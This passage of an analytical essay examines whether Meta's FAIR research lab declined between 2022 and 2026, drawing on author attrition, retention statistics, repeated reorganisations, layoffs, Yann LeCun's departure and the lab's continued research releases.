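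LLaMA lost authors faster than the other papers, but only slightly faster than OPT. Eight of LLaMA's fourteen authors had left thirteen months after publication, when it would have been six at OPT's rate.

The OPT team is the most useful comparison because it worked in the same lab and, by the Paris team's account, got the computing chips. By mid-2023, LLaMA had lost 43% of its authors and OPT 42%, according to The Wall Street Journal. About a third of all Meta researchers who had co-written papers on large language models had left. If the fight over compute had been the main reason for leaving, LLaMA should have lost a clearly larger share of its authors than OPT. However, the OPT paper was nine months older, and its team had seen Meta abandon their model. Still, the similar losses suggest that both teams had a common reason to leave, probably the strong demand for people who could build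 language models.

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to estimate what share of new employees were still at a company two years after joining. The figure was 80% for Anthropic, 78% for DeepMind, 67% for OpenAI and 64% for Meta. The Meta figure covers the whole company, since LinkedIn doesn't list its AI unit separately. All eleven LLaMA authors who left had been at Meta for more than two years, so SignalFire's method would still count them as retained.

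Even so, the Meta figure allows a rough calculation. If 64% of employees stay for two years, about 20% leave each year. At that rate, one or two of the fourteen authors would have left in the first half of 2023, and about six by May 2025. Seven left in those first six months, and eleven had left by May 2025. Of the seven who remained in July 2023, two or three would have left by May 2025 at the same rate, and four did. Losses were therefore far above Meta's usual rate in early 2023 but only slightly above it afterwards, and with so few people, the later difference of one or two could easily be chance.

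Other figures compare hiring with departures. SignalFire found that two engineers joined Meta for each one who left in the year to August 2025, the highest ratio among the large technology companies, according to Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025). Zeki Data used public information on 20,900 people at ten companies and counted only research and advanced engineering staff. For 2025, it found three hires per departure at Meta, 5.7 at OpenAI and 22 at Anthropic. At DeepMind, the ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

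These ratios depend as much on hiring as on departures. A lab that hires 600 people and loses 200 has a ratio of 3. If it hires 100 and loses 50, the ratio is 2, although far fewer people have left. Meta could therefore have a high ratio even if FAIR lost many people, especially if most of the hiring was for other teams. Neither company gives a separate figure for FAIR.

Zeki's data show that Meta was not alone in losing researchers in Europe. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all hires for research and advanced engineering jobs in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. By 2025–26 its share had fallen to 18.6%, and Mistral and Anthropic had gained the most. Meta gained too, hiring 21% of the people in these roles who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, second only to Anthropic's 25%.

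## Was FAIR dying a slow death?

The phrase "dying a slow death" comes from an unnamed former Meta employee quoted in *Meta's AI research lab is 'dying a slow death,' some insiders say* (Goldman, 2025). The article appeared on 10 April, the week after FAIR's head, Joelle Pineau, announced that she was leaving.

Goldman spoke to seven former employees, some of them anonymous. By their account, FAIR had lost resources, it no longer chose its own research, and its work was withering. The evidence is strongest for the second claim, especially after June 2025. FAIR probably also lost a large part of its staff that October, though no public figures show how much compute it had. Its research had clearly not withered in 2025, and there is too little information to judge 2026.

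Some of these people had been away from FAIR for years. One unnamed researcher left in 2021 and another in 2023. William Falcon, who runs the software company Lightning AI, did part of his doctorate at FAIR in 2019. They remembered the earlier lab, but they probably knew about its condition in 2025 mostly from other people.

### Five reorganisations in just over three years

| Date | What Meta did | What changed for FAIR |
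|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Broke up its central AI organisation | Moved into Reality Labs, the virtual and augmented reality division |
| February 2023 | Created GenAI | Lost Llama and some researchers to a product organisation |
| January 2024 | Combined FAIR and GenAI in one group | Came under joint management with a product team |
| June 2025 | Created Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL) | Came under Alexandr Wang, Meta's new chief AI officer |
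| August 2025 | Split MSL into four teams | Had to supply research for TBD Lab's models |

In 2022 Meta handed most of its applied AI teams to its product groups and moved FAIR, intact, into a product division. Meta (2022) promised that the lab's "mission and charter will remain unchanged". According to Goldman, many researchers left because of the move. But the Paris team built LLaMA within months, so belonging to a product division did not in itself prevent ambitious research.

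FAIR lost Llama, its best-known project, to the newly created GenAI, though accounts differ on when. Goldman credits FAIR with both the first Llama and Llama 2, and writes that GenAI took over afterwards. But the Llama 2 paper appeared under GenAI's name, and nine of its authors had worked on LLaMA or OPT at FAIR. GenAI therefore built Llama 2 with help from people from FAIR, and FAIR had lost control of Llama by July 2023, less than five months after presenting the first model.

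A former FAIR leader called the January 2024 merger with GenAI a "blow". Former employees told Goldman that Meta then steadily moved resources from open-ended research to products.

GenAI didn't benefit for long. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and critics accused the company of inflating its test scores. In Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, a January 2026 Financial Times interview, LeCun admitted that the results were "fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different tests. He said Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined GenAI. Meta formed AGI Foundations out of GenAI in May 2025 and dissolved it in August, so FAIR outlived the organisation that had overshadowed it.

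FAIR's new position was still weaker. Wang was 28 and had founded Scale AI, which labels data for training AI models. Meta had just invested $14.3 billion in Scale as part of the deal that brought him in. Goldman (2025) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet* that Wang was not a computer scientist and might not go over well with Meta's researchers.

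In August Wang divided MSL into TBD Lab, FAIR, a product team and an infrastructure team. *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?* (Glover, 2025) describes this as Meta's fourth AI overhaul in less than six months. LeCun and Rob Fergus, who had succeeded Pineau as FAIR's head, now reported to Wang. Wang acknowledged in his memo that such changes could be disruptive, but argued that the right structure would let Meta reach superintelligence faster.

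### Compute and staff

The former employees said FAIR got less compute than the teams working on generative AI. Meta told Goldman that it does not comment on how it allocates compute.

The claim is plausible, but even if true, it would be weak evidence of decline. Training a very large language model takes a great deal of compute, so a group that does this will usually need more than a lab with many smaller projects. Showing that FAIR was declining would require knowing whether its own compute supply fell, or how often it had to drop good projects for lack of chips. The 2022 dispute between the LLaMA and OPT teams doesn't help answer this, because both teams belonged to FAIR.

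Meta as a whole was not short of money. In April 2025 it planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure that year. Zuckerberg recalled in an interview with Cheeky Pint (2026, *Muse Wonder*) that at the end of 2025 the company was preparing to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion before it had seen its new models. If FAIR lacked chips in these years, it was probably mainly because Meta gave other teams priority.

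The evidence on staff is better. FAIR had about 1,000 employees in April 2025, according to a Financial Times figure that Goldman cites. In August, Meta stopped outside hiring and internal transfers across MSL, except those Wang personally approved. On 22 October it confirmed it was cutting roughly 600 jobs across FAIR and the product and infrastructure teams. Virginia Business' *Meta cutting 600 AI jobs even as it continues to hire more* (2025) reported that the cuts spared TBD Lab, which was still recruiting.

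Meta did not publish FAIR's share of the cuts. SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs* cites The New York Times for the claim that they fell mostly on FAIR. If "mostly" means more than half, the lab lost over 300 positions, or at least 30% of its April staff. The real percentage could be lower, because some members of AGI Foundations moved to FAIR in August and the lab may have grown. It could also be well above 30%, since 300 is only the minimum.

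Wang expected most of the affected employees to find other jobs at Meta, but FAIR would still lose any researcher who moved to a product team. The cuts included senior scientists such as Yuandong Tian.

Wang said the job cuts were meant to speed up work. In a smaller team, he wrote, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would have more responsibility. Nusca (2025), in *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs as it hires more*, took this as an attempt to make a company of 76,000 people act like a start-up. Wang also denied that Meta was reducing its investment in AI. That may well be true of MSL as a whole, but Meta cut jobs at FAIR while hiring for TBD Lab, which shows that it wanted more of the kind of work TBD Lab does.

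### Who chose the research

The researcher who left in 2021 recalled that FAIR's staff only had to propose a project to their manager before starting it, whether in robotics, computer vision or speech recognition. Former employees said that by 2025 Meta was putting everything into products.

Pineau disagreed. She told Goldman that Meta still strongly supported exploratory research and FAIR as a distinct organisation, and that she was leaving because the time was right for her personally. She was still a Meta employee, and departing executives seldom criticise their company in public, so her statement is weak evidence either way. Meta also said that it remained strongly committed to FAIR and that its "strategy and plans will not change as a result of recent developments". Less than three months later, Zuckerberg put the lab inside MSL.

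LeCun, who was running FAIR until Meta found a successor, gave the most detailed reply. "This is most definitely not the death of FAIR," he wrote to Goldman. He called it "more like a new beginning". He argued that because GenAI now handled the products, FAIR could return to advanced machine intelligence, or AMI, by which he meant machines that understand the world, reason and plan as efficiently as people and animals do.

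LeCun's main route to AMI was a world model, a system that learns largely from video to predict how the physical world behaves. He thinks language models are useful but will never reach human-level intelligence, because they learn too little about the physical world from text.

The plan depended on FAIR being free to ignore short-term product work, and the August 2025 reorganisation undermined that freedom. Under Wang's memo, FAIR became an "innovation engine" whose research would go directly into TBD Lab's training runs. Glover considered this a major shift for a lab that had always worked more like an academic institution. The Decoder's *LeCun now reports to Alexandr Wang* described FAIR more favourably, as Meta's main research hub.

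On 11 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave to found a start-up. At the VivaTech conference the following June, he said Zuckerberg had created TBD Lab to connect FAIR with the Llama organisation, and that it had pulled FAIR into its short-term objectives. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he also objected to talk of restricting publications.

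LeCun had made open publication of the lab's results a condition of joining Facebook in 2013. However, he described only talk of restrictions on publication, and it is unclear whether Meta adopted any.

LeCun gave Heikkilä several other reasons for leaving. Staying had become "politically difficult". The people Meta had hired for its superintelligence project were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning they believed in large language models alone. World models also had possible uses in jet engines and heavy industry, which didn't interest Meta. That last reason would have been a good one for starting a company even if FAIR had been thriving.

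He had a motive for telling each version of the story. In April 2025 he was a Meta executive looking for someone to run FAIR, so he had reason to reassure candidates. By the time he spoke to Heikkilä he was raising money for Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, whose business depends on investors believing that companies like Meta have chosen the wrong technology. He is its executive chairman, and Alex LeBrun, a co-founder of the French health-care AI company Nabla, is its chief executive.

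Wang's memo supports LeCun's account of FAIR being tied to TBD Lab, and Wang had no reason to help him make that case. But when Heikkilä asked LeCun about having a much younger boss, he said Wang wasn't telling him what to do. He also said Zuckerberg liked his research on world models, and at VivaTech he said Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, had backed it too. The pressure therefore seems to have fallen more on the lab than on LeCun's own project.

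LeCun had also complained of the opposite problem, telling Heikkilä that FAIR had "a lot of new ideas and really cool stuff" that GenAI should have used, but that GenAI kept to safe, proven methods. Wang's plan to feed FAIR's research into Meta's largest models could be seen as an answer to that complaint. But a lab that supplies another team's training runs has to work to that team's schedule and choose problems that team cares about.

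Falcon and Meijer, the former Meta research leader, agreed that companies were moving towards products but disputed that this was bad. Falcon called FAIR's early years a "honeymoon period" in which researchers could work like professors with more compute and better pay, and he considered the return to products a "natural evolution". Meijer went further, saying, "I think it is great if FAIR disappears." He thought companies that want fundamental research should give universities unconditional funding, and that their own labs should work closely with product teams.

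Another former FAIR researcher expected the pressure to pass. He thought companies first exploit a successful technology and then return to exploring new ones, and that they kept their research teams to be ready for that return. Google had made a similar change when it merged its two AI labs, Google Brain and DeepMind, and directed more of their work towards its Gemini models. The industry-wide trend makes it harder to blame Zuckerberg alone, though Meta chose to reorganise repeatedly.

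Meta's later results give Meijer's argument some support. Ars Technica's *Inside Meta's attempts to play catch-up with AI* (2026) called Muse Spark, which Meta produced within a year of Wang's arrival, the company's most credible model yet. Concentrating people and money on language models may have helped. But Meta also spent far more and hired many researchers from its rivals, so Muse Spark doesn't show that Meta had to weaken FAIR to catch up.

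### What FAIR still produced

A dying research lab should eventually publish less work, or less important work. FAIR lost much of its public visibility because it no longer made Meta's main language models, but that doesn't mean its other research had stopped.

In June 2025, two months after Goldman's article, FAIR released V-JEPA 2, a world model trained on more than a million hours of video. A version trained further on about 62 hours of robot recordings could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in its training data. In August FAIR released DINOv3, a model that learns to analyse images from unlabelled examples. Both projects were the kind of long-term research that the former employees feared was disappearing.

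The evidence for 2026 is weaker. ML Anthology's publication list, *Fergus, Rob*, includes two papers at that year's ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Fergus wrote one of them, *Cambrian-S*, with LeCun and twelve others. It is about how AI systems understand space in video. But both men also have posts at New York University, so the papers aren't a reliable measure of FAIR's work. The papers were also due in September 2025, before the layoffs.

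That delay affects any judgement based on publications. A project can take a year or more, so much of what a lab publishes after losing staff is work they began or finished before leaving. FAIR's strong 2025 is therefore good evidence against the claim that its research had withered by April of that year, but it can't show whether the lab recovered from losing perhaps a third or more of its staff, along with LeCun.

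Earlier FAIR projects are still in use, and Meta has continued to benefit from them after losing some of the people who did the research. In July 2026, Meta's *Reimagining Independence* promoted the University of Pittsburgh's use of two families of vision models, SAM and DINO, in robots that assist people. Piotr Dollár, who co-wrote the paper on the first SAM model, had already left for Thinking Machines.

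Meta's policy on openness has also shifted more than once. In August 2025 Wang's team was considering a closed model, and French Tech Journal wrote in June 2026 that Meta had "clammed up". But in September Albergotti described Muse as a new family of open source models. Releasing a model is different from letting researchers publish freely, so these shifts don't settle LeCun's complaint about publications.

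### FAIR in late 2026

FAIR still existed in May 2026. *Alexandr Wang on Meta*, SuanNi's summary of a podcast interview with Wang, lists it as part of MSL, alongside TBD Lab and the product team.

It is less clear who leads FAIR now. Fergus was in charge after the August 2025 reorganisation, and there is no reliable report that anyone has replaced him. *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* (Hale, June 2026) describes Dawn Song, a computer-security professor at Berkeley, as research chief. Her actual title is vice-president of AI research, and she reports to Nat Friedman, the head of MSL's product team, according to Wallstreetcn's *计算机安全第一人宋晓冬，加入Meta*. She brought colleagues from her company Virtue AI to work on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for users. Her appointment is therefore not evidence that she took over FAIR.

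Meta has published no headcount for FAIR since the October 2025 layoffs. The company cut more jobs in May 2026, but it is not publicly known whether any of them were at FAIR.
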